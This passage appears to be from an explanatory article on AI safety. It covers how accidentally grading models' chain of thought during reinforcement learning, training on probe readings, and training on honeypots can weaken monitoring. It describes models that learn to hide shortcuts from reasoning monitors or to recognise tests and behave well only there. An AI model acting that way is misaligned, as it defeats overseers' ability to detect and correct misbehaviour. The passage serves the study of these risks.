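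Exposing the reasoning to a grader does not always have a measurable effect. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had accidentally assessed the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had a policy against such grading and discovered it with a new automated system. It found no clear reduction in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

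Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake in its own training.

OpenAI's and Google's findings are compatible if the strength of the pressure matters. A grader that can read the reasoning may still base its score mainly on the answer, so the model has little reason to change what it writes. In Google's small run, the penalty for shortcuts applied to the text that revealed them. OpenAI still expects monitoring to deteriorate under enough pressure and has kept its policy.

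Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training against interpretability readings also makes them much less useful for monitoring. An activation probe on live traffic doesn't cause this problem just by producing scores, because the model's weights stay the same unless someone uses those scores in training.

Measurements can also influence training through engineers' decisions. If engineers test several versions of a model and discard any that visibly take shortcuts, they may keep one whose shortcuts are harder to see. Redwood Research raises a similar worry about honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Training on honeypots, or on examples that resemble them, might make the model better at recognising tests. Its good behaviour in later tests would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves with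 users.
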